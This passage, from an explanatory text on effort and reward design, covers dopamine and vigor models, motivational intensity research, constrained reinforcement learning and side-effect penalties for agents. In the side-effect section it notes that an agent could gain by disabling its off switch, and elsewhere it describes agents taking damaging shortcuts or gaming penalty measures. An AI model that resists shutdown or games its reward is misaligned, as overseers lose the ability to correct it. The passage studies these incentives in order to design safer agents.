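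By the formula, this cut makes the best delay √(1/0.4), or about 1.6, times as long, however many presses a pellet takes. The pattern comes from the time rats spend eating. Suppose a healthy rat takes 1 second to press and 5 seconds to eat a pellet. If one press earns a pellet, slower pressing lengthens each round from 6 seconds to 6.6, and the rat makes about 9 per cent fewer presses in a session. If a pellet takes 16 presses, each round grows from 21 seconds to about 30, and the rat makes about 31 per cent fewer presses. Niv and colleagues therefore predict that timing individual presses will reveal slowing even on the easiest schedule.

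Later experiments support parts of this proposal. The review *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes a study by Ulrik Beierholm and colleagues in which people had to spot the odd item out for a reward. They responded faster when the average reward rate was higher, and this link was stronger in people who had taken L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, than in those who had taken a placebo. Neuroscience News' *The Role of Dopamine in Motivation and Learning* reports a 2015 study that measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens over several timescales. From minute to minute, dopamine rose and fell with the reward rate and with how vigorously the animals worked. But it also changed from second to second with the animals' estimate of future reward, so it reflects more than the average reward rate.

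*Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) tested the proposal by giving healthy people two tasks that involved decisions about effort. It concluded that dopamine changes how vigorously people act by some route other than the value of their time. This casts doubt on the claim that dopamine signals r, but not on the square-root rule for how fast an animal should work.

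The brain mechanism is hard to identify from speed alone because different changes can produce the same delay in the formula. A person with a C of 4 and an r of 1 should take 2 seconds over an action. That doubles to 4 seconds if the brain underestimates r by a factor of four, or if the action feels four times as effortful. *Computational Modeling of Parkinson's Disease Across Scales*, a review, describes both explanations for the slow movements of people with Parkinson's disease, who lose dopamine-producing cells. In some models, patients undervalue their time, and in others they experience movement as more effortful.

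Choices can help separate the two. Undervaluing time should make a rat slower but no less willing to climb a barrier for four pellets. Niv and colleagues therefore predict that, on the first trial after losing dopamine, a rat will still choose the barrier but take longer over it, and that its preference will change only as it learns from the weakened food signal. A 2005 experiment by Franziska Denk and colleagues found that dopamine-depleted rats took longer to reach the food when they chose the barrier.

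### Effort that follows difficulty

In Niv and colleagues' model, a better reward makes an animal work harder. Jack Brehm, an American psychologist, argued that for many tasks a better reward should not change how hard people work. His motivational intensity theory, which he developed from the 1970s onwards, assumes that people avoid wasting resources. They therefore put in only as much effort as a task requires, provided that success is possible and worth that effort. The reward sets the most effort a person is willing to make, which Brehm called potential motivation, and the difficulty of the task sets the effort the person actually makes. If the task requires more than that maximum, the person gives up and makes almost no effort.

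Gendolla, Wright and Richter (2019), in *Advancing Issues in Motivation Intensity Research*, illustrate this with a person who could lift a certain weight and would do so for $10. Offering $20 or $30 shouldn't change the effort, because the weight is the same. If the weight is too heavy to lift, or the person wouldn't lift it even for $30, effort should be low at all three payments.

The theory makes an exception for tasks of unknown difficulty, such as an exam set by a new teacher. Someone who doesn't know how much effort a task needs can still avoid putting in more than success is worth, so effort should rise with the reward. Effort should also rise with the reward when people can choose how much to do, as when they earn $1 for every lift.

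These exceptions explain why the predictions of Brehm's theory and the lever-pressing model differ. Suppose an effort of e has a cost of e² and success is worth 50. If a person knows that a task needs an effort of 4, the best effort is 4, and it stays 4 if the reward doubles. Now suppose the person doesn't know how much effort the task needs, and every level from 0 to 10 is equally likely. An effort of e then has an e/10 chance of success, and the best effort is the reward divided by 20, which is 2.5 for a reward of 50 and 5 for a reward of 100. The person maximizes reward minus cost in both cases, but the best effort rises with the reward only when the required effort is unknown. The rat's situation is like the second case, because pressing faster keeps getting it more food.

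To test the theory, psychologists need to measure effort, and Gendolla and colleagues recommend doing this by measuring the heart's response. People's own reports may be flattering or mistaken, and performance can mislead because a less able person may try harder to get the same score. Gendolla and colleagues prefer to measure the pre-ejection period, the interval between the electrical signal that starts a heartbeat and the opening of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. It lasts about 100 milliseconds at rest and shortens when the sympathetic nervous system prepares the body for action. Systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure during a heartbeat, is a reasonable substitute, though the width of the blood vessels also affects it. In a typical study, participants rest for about ten minutes and then work on a task for about five, and the researchers measure the change.

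In *Task difficulty effects on cardiac activity*, Richter, Friedrich and Gendolla (2008) gave 64 participants a memory task at four levels of difficulty, the last of which was impossible. As difficulty increased over the first three levels, participants' pre-ejection period shortened more and their systolic blood pressure rose more. At the impossible level, both responses were small, as the theory predicts for people who have given up.

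Reward should affect the point at which people quit. In an experiment by Eubanks, Wright and Williams (2002), participants could win either $10 or $100 on a recognition memory task that ranged from very easy to very difficult. With $100 at stake, their heart rate response grew with each increase in difficulty. With $10 at stake, it grew at first but fell at the two hardest levels. On easy versions of the task, the larger prize didn't increase the response. In *Implicit achievement motive limits the impact of task difficulty*, Mazeres, Brinkmann and Richter (2019) found the same pattern when they compared people with a strong or weak desire to achieve. Among their 68 participants, the cardiac response to an easy arithmetic task was low in both groups, but the response to a difficult task was stronger in people with a strong desire to achieve.

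Some evidence also supports the exception for unknown difficulty. Richter and Gendolla offered participants either an attractive or an unattractive poster for succeeding at a memory task. When participants knew that the task was short and easy, their blood pressure response was low whichever poster they could win. When they didn't know how many strings of letters they would have to memorise, their response was larger for the attractive poster than for the unattractive one.

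Tiredness can increase or decrease effort, depending on the task. Wright, Martin and Bland (2003) tired some participants with a difficult counting task, then offered everyone a prize for reaching either a low or a high standard in mental arithmetic. Tired participants had a stronger blood pressure response than rested ones when the standard was low, and a weaker one when it was high. The theory's explanation is that tired people need more effort for the same result. Suppose success is worth 50 and the cost of effort is its square, so the most effort success can justify is √50, or about 7.1. A rested person needs an effort of 4 for the low standard and 6 for the high one, and a tired person needs 50% more. The tired person then puts in 6 for the low standard but gives up on the high one, which would take 9.

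Richter, Gendolla and Wright, who have all spent years developing motivational intensity theory, conclude in *Three Decades of Research on Motivational Intensity Theory* (2016) that most studies support it, but they also discuss findings that do not fit. The clearest results in the $10 and $100 experiment came from heart rate. Gendolla and colleagues consider heart rate harder to interpret than the other measures because it can also rise when the body's calming system becomes less active. In *Impact of pain on mental effort assessed as cardiovascular reactivity*, blood pressure and heart rate changed as the theory predicted when participants worked in pain, but the pre-ejection period mostly did not.

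Small samples are another worry. The 2008 experiment averaged 16 participants per difficulty level. *Does a difficult memory span task increase cardiovascular reactivity* compared an easy with a difficult memory task in a larger sample of 114 young adults, and found stronger responses to the difficult one on every measure, including the pre-ejection period. That makes the link between difficulty and effort fairly secure. But a comparison of two levels can't show whether effort collapses when a task becomes impossible, or whether a larger reward delays the collapse, so those claims still rest on the smaller studies.

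### Choosing how hard to concentrate

Brehm's theory assumes that a task has a required level of effort. Many mental tasks have no such level, because concentrating harder just makes mistakes less likely. Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen proposed a more general rule in *The Expected Value of Control* (2013). By control they mean the mental effort of following a goal against habit, as when a person who sees the word "red" printed in green ink has to name the ink. The brain has to select what to concentrate on and how intensely. For every option, the expected value of control is

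(chance of each outcome × its value, summed over all outcomes) − cost of control

The value of an outcome includes any later rewards it makes possible, and the cost rises with intensity. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen suggest that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, estimates these values and selects the option with the highest value. Their formula resembles the one for net motivation, with intensity as part of the choice.

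Suppose a person can concentrate at level 1, 2 or 3, at a cost of 1, 4 or 9, on tasks with the following chances of success.

| Task | Chance of success at levels 1, 2 and 3 | Best level for a reward of 20 | Best level for a reward of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90%, 95%, 97% | 1 | 1 |
| Hard | 50%, 80%, 95% | 2 | 3 |
| Nearly impossible | 10%, 15%, 20% | 1 | 1 |

On the hard task with a reward of 20, the three levels score 9, 12 and 10, so level 2 is best. With a reward of 40, they score 19, 28 and 29, so level 3 is best. The size of the reward affects effort only on this task. Brehm's pattern appears without a special rule for giving up, since effort is low on the easy task because extra concentration is hardly needed and on the nearly impossible one because it hardly helps.

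The theories make different predictions about a hard task that the person already considers worth doing. Under Brehm's theory, doubling the reward shouldn't change effort, because the difficulty is the same. Under the expected value of control, doubling it should increase effort if concentrating harder improves the chance of success. Most of the experiments above can't distinguish the theories, since both predict that a larger reward will increase effort on difficult tasks and have little effect on easy ones. A better test would first measure how success depends on effort, then vary the reward on a task that people are clearly willing to do. This measurement is needed because the expected value of control can fit almost any result if researchers can choose the cost and success curves afterwards. Brehm's theory makes fewer assumptions and is easier to refute.

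### When effort has a value of its own

All these theories treat effort only as a cost, as Hull did. Under his law of least effort, an animal that can get the same reward in several ways will learn to take the one that requires the least work. This law doesn't easily explain why people climb mountains or solve crosswords.

Robert Eisenberger, an American psychologist, proposed in his theory of learned industriousness (1992) that when hard work regularly leads to a reward, the feeling of working hard becomes rewarding in itself. A sound that regularly precedes food becomes rewarding in much the same way. People who have learned to find effort rewarding then work harder at other tasks. Rewarding people for easy work should make them lazier.

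Cameron, Pierce and So (2004) tested both predictions. Participants worked on an easy or a difficult task, with or without a reward, and then had a period when they could choose what to do. In that period, rewarded participants did better than unrewarded ones if their task had been difficult, and worse if it had been easy. There seems to be an upper limit on useful difficulty, though. In a 1998 study by Drucker and colleagues, training on a moderately hard computer task made people persist longer with anagrams, but training on the hardest version did not. The participants couldn't succeed at that version, so their effort had gone unrewarded.

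In a laboratory experiment with 121 participants, Clay and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, based rewards in a memory task on cardiovascular signs of effort. Participants who had earned rewards this way later preferred harder arithmetic problems, although they knew they would get nothing more for solving them. This makes it less likely that earlier rewards affect later effort only by changing what people expect. Expectation alone could explain why someone quits a difficult anagram after a series of easy successes, since they may think it is insoluble without feeling any differently about effort.

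In the formula, learned industriousness could either make effort less costly or add an intrinsic reward for it. Suppose again that effort costs its square and the chance of success is 50 per cent. If training halves the cost weight, an effort of 3 needs an external reward of 9 instead of 18, and an effort of 6 needs 36 instead of 72. If training instead adds an intrinsic reward of 2 for every unit of effort, an effort of 3 needs an external reward of 6, and an effort of 6 needs 48. When there is no external reward, the best effort is zero with the lower cost weight but 1 with the intrinsic reward, because the first unit of effort costs 1 and earns 2. People will therefore look for work with no external reward only if effort has become intrinsically rewarding.

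In *The Effort Paradox* (2018), Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola describe how people and animals avoid effort yet often value things more because of the effort involved. People will pay more for a box they have assembled than for an identical one assembled by someone else. Many animals will work for food even when the same food is in an open dish nearby. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola accept that effort is costly but argue that it can also add value, sometimes to what it produces and sometimes to the activity itself.

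Some of these examples have explanations in which effort is still purely undesirable. An animal that works for food beside a full dish may be gathering information about a source it will need when the dish is empty. Food may also seem better after hard work because the work was unpleasant. Pigeons prefer a coloured light that has followed many pecks to one that has followed few, even when both lead to the same food. Thomas Zentall has attributed this to contrast, meaning that the bird's situation improves more after many pecks and the bird associates that improvement with the light.

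Mountaineers may likewise be climbing for the view, the skill or the admiration of other climbers, all of which would count as rewards for the outcome. That explanation works less well for the participants in Clay and colleagues' study, who had little to gain from choosing harder sums. The evidence best fits a mixed view in which effort always has a cost and training can add a reward that offsets some of it, though people who enjoy hard work still get tired and stop.

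### Why a drive needs a ceiling

Suppose a designer makes an agent persistent by increasing its drive whenever a task gets harder. The drive is the largest effort cost the agent will accept, the effort cost is the square of the effort, and the designer always sets the drive 1 above that cost. The drive is then 10 at an effort of 3, 101 at an effort of 10, and 10,001 at an effort of 100. Net motivation, the drive minus the cost, is always 1, so the agent never gives up. If the designer instead caps the drive at 50, the agent quits any task that needs an effort above √50, or about 7.1. A 50 per cent chance of success halves the capped drive to 25, and the agent then quits above an effort of 5.

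An uncapped drive also makes damage more acceptable to the agent. Suppose a task needs an effort of 100, so the designer sets the drive at 10,001. The agent then finds a shortcut that needs an effort of only 10 but does damage with a weighted penalty of 5,000. Doing the task properly scores 10,001 − 100² = 1, and the shortcut scores 10,001 − 10² − 5,000 = 4,901. The agent prefers the shortcut because a drive high enough to justify the hard work also outweighs the damage. With the drive capped at 50, both options score far below zero, and the agent does neither.

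Basing the drive on the agent's actual effort rather than the expected difficulty would remove the advantage of the shortcut. But if the reward equals the effort plus 1, the agent has no reason to choose the easier of two harmless routes, and if the reward is 10 per cent more than the effort, it will prefer the harder one. Learned industriousness carries the same risk for a machine, because an agent that finds effort rewarding may make unnecessary work for itself.

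Capping the drive doesn't by itself limit total effort if the agent keeps underestimating the task. Suppose the drive is 50 and the agent expects the task to take 20 units of effort. After using 20, it discovers that the task will take another 20. It can't recover the first 20, so it compares 50 with the remaining 20 and carries on. If this happens every time, the agent will have used 100 units after five rounds on something worth 50, and it will still be willing to continue. Subtracting past effort from the drive prevents this. The agent has 30 left after the first round, which is enough for another 20, but only 10 left after the second, so it quits. Some developers give language models a similar allowance of tokens, based on the difficulty of the question.

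An agent with a ceiling on its drive will abandon some tasks that its designer would have wanted it to finish. If a delivery of medicine is worth 200 to a hospital, it justifies an effort of up to √200, or about 14.1, but a robot with its drive capped at 50 turns back when its effort reaches √50, or about 7.1. The designer can correct this by raising the cap for medicine to its full value of 200 and leaving it there when the road turns out to be longer than expected.

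## Simulated robots that pay for movement and damage

Unlike a person, a simulated robot doesn't get tired, so it can run its motors at full power indefinitely. A designer who wants it to move efficiently has to include a penalty for movement in its reward.

The usual test case is HalfCheetah, a flat, two-legged running robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. It belongs to Gymnasium, a free collection of test tasks. Twenty times a second, the agent chooses a torque, or turning force, between −1 and 1 for each of six joints. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation gives the reward for each step as

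reward = 1 × forward speed − 0.1 × (a₁² + a₂² + … + a₆²)

where a₁ to a₆ are the torques. Forward speed is the external reward, the sum of squares is the intrinsic cost, and 0.1 is the cost weight. Full torque at every joint costs 0.6 per step, so it is worthwhile if it makes the robot more than 0.6 metres per second faster than using no torque at all. Because the formula squares the torques, two joints at half torque cost half as much as one joint at full torque, which encourages the agent to spread the work.

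Ant, a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints, receives a larger penalty for its torques. Farama Foundation's *Ant* page gives this penalty a weight of 0.5, so full torque at all eight joints subtracts 4 from the reward at each step. Ant also receives a reward of 1 for every step in which its body stays at a healthy height, and a small penalty for contact forces.

### Standing still and thrashing about

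An untrained agent tries torques roughly at random. If every torque from −1 to 1 is equally likely, its square averages 1/3, and the torques on Ant's eight joints together reduce the reward by about 1.33 per step. An Ant that stays still has no torque penalty and receives 1 per step for being healthy. The agent can therefore learn to stay still long before it finds a way of walking that earns more reward.

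*Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) describes this trap for an eight-jointed robot with a cost weight of 1 and a reward of 0.35 for each metre per second. Random torques incur a penalty of about 2.67 per step, and the robot would have to move at 7.6 metres per second to offset it.

A bonus for staying upright can also lead a robot to stand still, even when the penalty for movement is small. The simulated Humanoid in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) could collect 5,000 points, less a small torque penalty, by standing still for 1,000 steps. The search kept producing policies that stood still, so the researchers subtracted the bonus during training. But without any bonus, a high energy penalty can make the reward negative at every step. If the episode ends when the robot falls, it then gets the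 highest total reward by falling immediately. *Fast and Efficient Locomotion via Learned Gait Transitions* (2021) cut the energy weight from 0.37 to 0.037 for one energy-inefficient controller to keep the reward positive.

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, measured both extremes on a simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. They rewarded it for forward speed and subtracted a fixed weight times its power use in watts. The power figures include a penalty for its legs hitting its body.

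| Cost weight | Average speed (m/s) | Average power (W) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.00 | 55 |
| 0.001 | 1.25 | 775 |
| 0.0003 | 1.24 | 1,557 |
| 0.0001 | 1.24 | 1,656 |

At the highest weight the robot stood still. At the lowest it used more than twice the power that it used at 0.001, for no extra speed. (The three moving robots all reached the end of the course early, which limited their average speed to about 1.25 metres per second.)

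Even at the highest weight, walking could have scored better than standing still. In another part of the experiment, Bohez and colleagues trained robots that walked at 0.55 metres per second on 143 watts. With a weight of 0.003, that walk would score 0.55 − 0.43 = 0.12, while standing still scores −0.16. The agents that stood still had failed to find this better policy. A robot that stands still may therefore need a lower weight early in training, even if the final weight is reasonable. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends starting the control-cost weight at 0 and raising it as needed.

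*Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) explains that when the reward doesn't penalize torque, the best policy may be to switch constantly between its two extremes. Engineers call this bang-bang control, and it wastes energy and wears out real motors. Bohez and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart using the task reward alone, and it kept pushing the cart hard from side to side. They trained another agent to use as little force as it could while still doing the task well. In the second half of each attempt, the two earned almost the same reward, 1.000 and 0.998 out of 1, but their average force penalties were 1.459 and 0.013.

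An energy penalty can also change how a robot moves. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, to cross rough ground. The robot bounded when trained without an energy penalty and trotted when trained with one, although nobody had specified a gait. Its cost of transport, the energy used divided by the robot's weight and the distance travelled, was 1.18 without the penalty and 0.28 with it.

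The trotting robot reached less difficult terrain in simulation, level 3.1 compared with 3.7, but it did better in reality. On a course with two platforms and a ramp, a physical Go2 succeeded in four of five attempts with the trotting policy and in none with the bounding one. Kordos and colleagues suggest that the bounding robot, which spent about a quarter of its time in the air, was more sensitive to small timing errors. In simulation, adding a 20-millisecond delay disrupted the bounding robot's speed control far more than the trotting robot's, which supports this explanation.

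Other robots become less reliable when energy use is penalised more heavily. Li, Bhimwal and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, studied a two-wheeled robot that uses propellers to help it up steps. As they raised the weight of the energy penalty from 0 to 8, the energy used to climb one 6-centimetre step fell from 740 to 505 joules. The share of attempts in which the simulated robot climbed at least one step fell from 52.6 per cent to 39.8 per cent at a weight of 4, held steady at 6, and dropped to 11.8 per cent at 8. They compared energy only between attempts that climbed the same number of steps, because a robot that stops climbing early also uses little energy. They trained each version only once, so the exact weight at which reliability drops sharply may be partly due to chance.

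### A price or a cap

Trading some speed for energy is reasonable, but a designer who penalises a robot for hitting people rarely means to let it hit them to save time. A fixed penalty allows this because the agent can accept the penalty whenever the reward is large enough, as the parcel robot did in the greenhouse.

Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit instead. The agent has to

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

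where d is the cap on total cost in an episode. Researchers have converted HalfCheetah in this way for both kinds of cost. *Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2026) removes the torque penalty from the reward and caps the sum of squared torques at 1,500 over 1,000 steps, a quarter of the possible maximum. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) imposes a speed limit, set at half the speed that an unconstrained agent reaches.

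Most learning algorithms can only maximise a single number, so many designers turn the cap back into a penalty with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ (lambda). The agent maximises

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

while a second rule adjusts λ after each round of training:

new λ = old λ + η × (measured cost − d), or 0 if that is negative

The step size η (eta) sets how fast λ changes. While the agent's cost is above the cap, the bracket is positive and λ rises, and it falls once the cost drops below the cap. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

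Suppose a warehouse robot can take short cuts through an aisle where people work. Taking x short cuts in a shift gives it a reward of 10x − x²/2, so each short cut adds a little less than the one before. Each also causes one near miss, and the cap is four near misses per shift. With a multiplier of λ, the robot's best choice is to take 10 − λ short cuts. Training starts with λ at zero and η at 0.5.

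| Round | λ | Short cuts | Near misses above the cap | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 4.75 | 0.75 | 5.625 |

The multiplier λ approaches 6, at which the robot takes four short cuts. A designer who knew this in advance could have set a fixed penalty of 6 and got the same result. But if short cuts become twice as valuable, a robot with that fixed penalty takes seven. Under the cap, further training raises λ to 12 and the robot still takes four.

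The right fixed penalty also varies between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and looked for the highest at which agents kept more than 75 per cent of the reward they earned with no penalty. That multiplier was 10 in HalfCheetah, 30 in Ant and only 1 in a simple navigation task called DarkRoom. The paper's adaptive multiplier peaked within the first three episodes in HalfCheetah and Ant, then slowly declined as the agents adjusted.

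An ordinary multiplier stops changing when training ends, so the penalty doesn't rise if shortcuts later double in value. A cap also permits any number of near misses up to its limit. The warehouse robot always uses its full allowance of four. If three had earned it the most reward, λ would have stayed at zero and none of them would have been penalized. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the penalty starts only after a violation, so the correction can come late.

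The multiplier can also overshoot. With η at 2, the warehouse robot eventually alternates between six short cuts and two, so it meets the cap on average but breaks it every other round. Real agents can oscillate even with small step sizes, because their behaviour takes time to respond to a change in the multiplier. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) uses a remedy from engineering that adjusts the multiplier according to past violations, the current violation, and whether costs are rising or falling. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances. It reports less oscillation during training and better results than earlier methods, but only in simulation.

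### How well caps work

Bohez and colleagues reversed the usual arrangement by setting a minimum speed of 0.5 metres per second and minimising power. Their Minitaur robot averaged 0.55 metres per second on 143 watts. Fixed cost weights did worse, even when speed above the minimum was not rewarded. With a weight of 0.001, the robot averaged 0.63 metres per second on 251 watts.

Kordos and colleagues compared caps and penalties on their four-legged robot, which had to keep quantities such as joint torque, speed and acceleration within safe limits. They measured how often the robot exceeded the limit it broke most often.

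| Treatment of the limits | Share of steps over the limit |
|---|---|
| Constraints | 0.5% |
| Penalties subtracted from the reward | 1.9% |
| No treatment | 53.4% |

The training algorithm enforces the robot's limits without a Lagrange multiplier. When the robot exceeds a limit, the algorithm treats the episode as if it had some chance of ending there, up to 25 per cent for a large violation. The robot loses that share of its reward for the step and of everything it would have earned afterwards. Doubling the reward for speed would halve the relative weight of a fixed penalty, but it also doubles this proportional loss. The method works only while the expected future reward is positive, since a robot with negative expected reward would gain from ending the episode.

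The comparison somewhat favours the constraints. Kordos and colleagues tried only three penalty weights, 0.1, 10 and 50, and only 10 produced a stable trot. They also trained fewer copies of the penalised robot. Tuning the penalty more carefully might close some of the gap, although avoiding that tuning is a major reason to use constraints.

An agent can meet a cap on expected cost and still cause rare disasters. If the cap is 25, it may cause no damage in nine episodes and 250 units in the tenth. In *Saute RL* (2022), a simulated car had to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards. Without any safety method, its average safety cost during training was 19.9, and the worst 1 per cent of episodes had costs of at least 68. A multiplier with the engineering remedy lowered the average to 13.7, but the figure for the worst 1 per cent rose to 83.

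With the paper's own method, the agent can see how much of its safety allowance remains at each moment and can become more careful as the allowance runs out. This lowered the average cost to 0.22 and the 90th and 99th percentile costs to zero, while the task score fell only from 2.96 to 2.81. The improvement came from limiting the cost of each episode instead of the average cost over many episodes.

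### Penalties for side effects

Penalties and caps both require a list of harms, and a designer who remembers to penalise broken vases may forget about mugs. Side-effect penalties are meant to cover such omissions with a general measure of how much an agent changes its surroundings.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) charges an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. The reachability of a state is the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy for getting there, where N is the number of steps it takes. With γ at 1, this is simply the probability of ever getting there. The penalty compares the current state with a baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on its latest step:

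penalty = average over all states s of max(0, reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state)

The designer multiplies a measure of the agent's side effects by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. In a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can never get it out. An agent with no side-effect penalty takes that route, while one with a suitable penalty takes a longer route that leaves the box movable.

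In a room with ten squares, a mug and a vase, an agent can break either object but not repair it. The agent's position and the condition of the two objects give 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 states. With γ = 1, breaking the mug first makes the 20 states with an intact mug unreachable, so the penalty is 20/40 = 0.5. The penalty for breaking the vase first would be the same, however valuable the vase was. Breaking the second object adds only 10/40 = 0.25, because half the states are already unreachable. With more objects, the third would add 0.125, and the total would never exceed 1. If the penalty's weight is 8 and breaking either object saves the agent 3 points of effort, the agent spares both while they are intact, because the weighted penalty for breaking one is 4. But if it breaks one by accident, the weighted penalty for breaking the other is only 2, so it breaks that one on purpose.

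Attainable utility preservation replaces the list of states with a set of extra goals. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it estimates how well it could achieve each of them after an action, compared with after doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets out the method, which in simplified form is

penalty = λ × (|Q₁(action) − Q₁(nothing)| + |Q₂(action) − Q₂(nothing)| + …) ÷ scale

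Q₁ is the best return the agent could expect on the first extra goal, and so on. The scale is often the sum of the values after doing nothing. The designer usually fixes the weight λ. Suppose there are three extra goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Pushing the box into the corner changes their values to 10, 4 and 9. The changes add up to 7, so with λ at 15 the penalty is 15 × 7/30 = 3.5. Picking up a master key might change the values to 16, 11 and 10, which gives the same penalty.

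Penalizing an agent for gains as well as losses in its ability to achieve goals matters for safety. If people are about to switch an agent off, disabling the switch improves its chances of achieving almost every goal. Attainable utility preservation penalizes such gains, while relative reachability does not.

The extra goals need not relate to what the designer wants. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that randomly generated goals were enough to make agents cautious but still effective, and that versions of the method compared favourably with a reachability penalty in several gridworlds. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) explains this by arguing that an agent that keeps many arbitrary goals achievable will often keep the right one achievable too, so people can correct a badly specified reward later.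 However, the gridworlds are tiny, and an agent in a real building could only estimate which goals it could still achieve.

Both penalties are zero when the agent does nothing, so too high a weight stops it from acting, just as an energy penalty can make a robot stand still. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts λ during use to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This resembles adjusting a Lagrange multiplier, and it depends on someone recognising which outcomes are undesirable.

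The choice of baseline can also make an agent undo its own good work. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the vase breaks in the baseline, so saving it counts as a side effect. The agent can collect its reward, then put the vase back on the belt to avoid any further penalty. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, because once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe. But this second baseline gives the agent no reason to close a door it has left open, since doing nothing leaves the door open.

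Some harms barely affect either measure. An agent that reads private letters and puts them back leaves every physical state as reachable as before. Attainable utility preservation measures the agent's own ability to achieve goals, so it may not penalize damage that matters only to other people.

### Costs that nobody measures

The designer therefore still has to specify each harm and how to measure it. Neither a penalty nor a cap applies to harm that isn't measured. Harm that is included in the reward may still be measured badly. Ant's reward subtracts 0.0005 times the sum of the robot's squared contact forces, but the code first limits each force reading to between −1 and 1. With 78 readings, the penalty can't exceed about 0.04 per step, however hard the robot crashes. The robot could offset the maximum penalty by moving 4 centimetres per second faster.

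An agent can also reduce a measured penalty without saving anything useful. *Physical Imitation Learning* (2026) warns that a robot penalized for energy used per unit of distance could improve its score by steering around obstacles, since moving the same distance over easy ground takes less energy.

Li and colleagues' energy penalty is based on an estimate of wheel power from commanded speed, so it is no larger for a stalled wheel than for one turning freely. The robot therefore had no extra incentive to stop pushing when it was stuck. In physical tests, it sometimes leaned against a step with its wheels slipping and did not back away. In the run with the highest energy use, it wedged its chassis against a step and used 1,788 joules, compared with an average of 823 for the completed climbs in the main test. Li and colleagues don't identify a single cause for the lack of recovery, and the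 robot also had little practice at recovering from large leans.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses a model trained on images and text to score how well a scene matches a written description of something undesirable. A high score helps to raise the Lagrange multiplier. This could catch some harms that nobody has programmed a sensor to detect, but only if someone has described them and they are visible to the camera.

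## Curiosity as a reward of its own

The Minitaur that stood still could have earned a reward by walking, but it never found a way to do so at a reasonable cost. Other agents go unrewarded because the reward is too far away. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017), agents searched for a vest in a nine-room maze from the video game Doom. They received a reward of 1 for finding the vest and 0 for everything else. The shortest route from the farthest starting room took about 350 steps, and each attempt ended after 2,100. An agent that moves at random almost never reaches the vest from there, so its attempts all return 0. Its critic correctly learns to predict 0 everywhere, so no action looks better than any other.

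Designers therefore add an intrinsic reward that the agent can earn from the start, usually for meeting something new:

reward = external reward + u × curiosity bonus

In the formula for net motivation, u is the weight on intrinsic reward. A simple intrinsic reward is a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a state. The fourth visit earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Counting visits works in a small grid, but a robot with a camera rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so nearly every state would look new.

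### Searching for a better reward

A bonus for novelty pays the agent for something its designer doesn't want in itself. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked when this is worth doing. They separated the reward an agent learns from and the measure by which its designer judges it, which they call fitness. They then searched for

the best reward function = the one whose learner achieves the highest average fitness

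One candidate reward is fitness itself, so the best candidate can't do worse than that. Only an experiment can show whether another candidate does better.

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated animal lived in a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two corners. Each closed box held food, which escaped unless the animal ate it on the step after opening the box. Each meal added 1 to the animal's fitness. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the animal's hunger and on whether each box was open.

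In one version, there was no food for the first half of the animal's 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave a reward of 0.3 or 0.5 after a meal. A hungry animal lost 0.05 on most steps but only 0.01 when it had just opened a box. It therefore learned to run between the boxes and open them long before this brought any food, and it was ready when food appeared. Animals rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box for it to close again, which brought fewer meals. Under some other reward functions, animals kept both boxes open even more often but spent too little time eating.

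The second experiment produced a much larger gap. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm that it could see only when standing on it. After each meal, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird planned its moves as if its current observation contained everything relevant, so it ignored which corridors it had just checked. Singh and colleagues let the reward include a recency term, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The term rises from 0.5 for an action last taken 2 steps ago to 0.99 for one last taken 100 steps ago.

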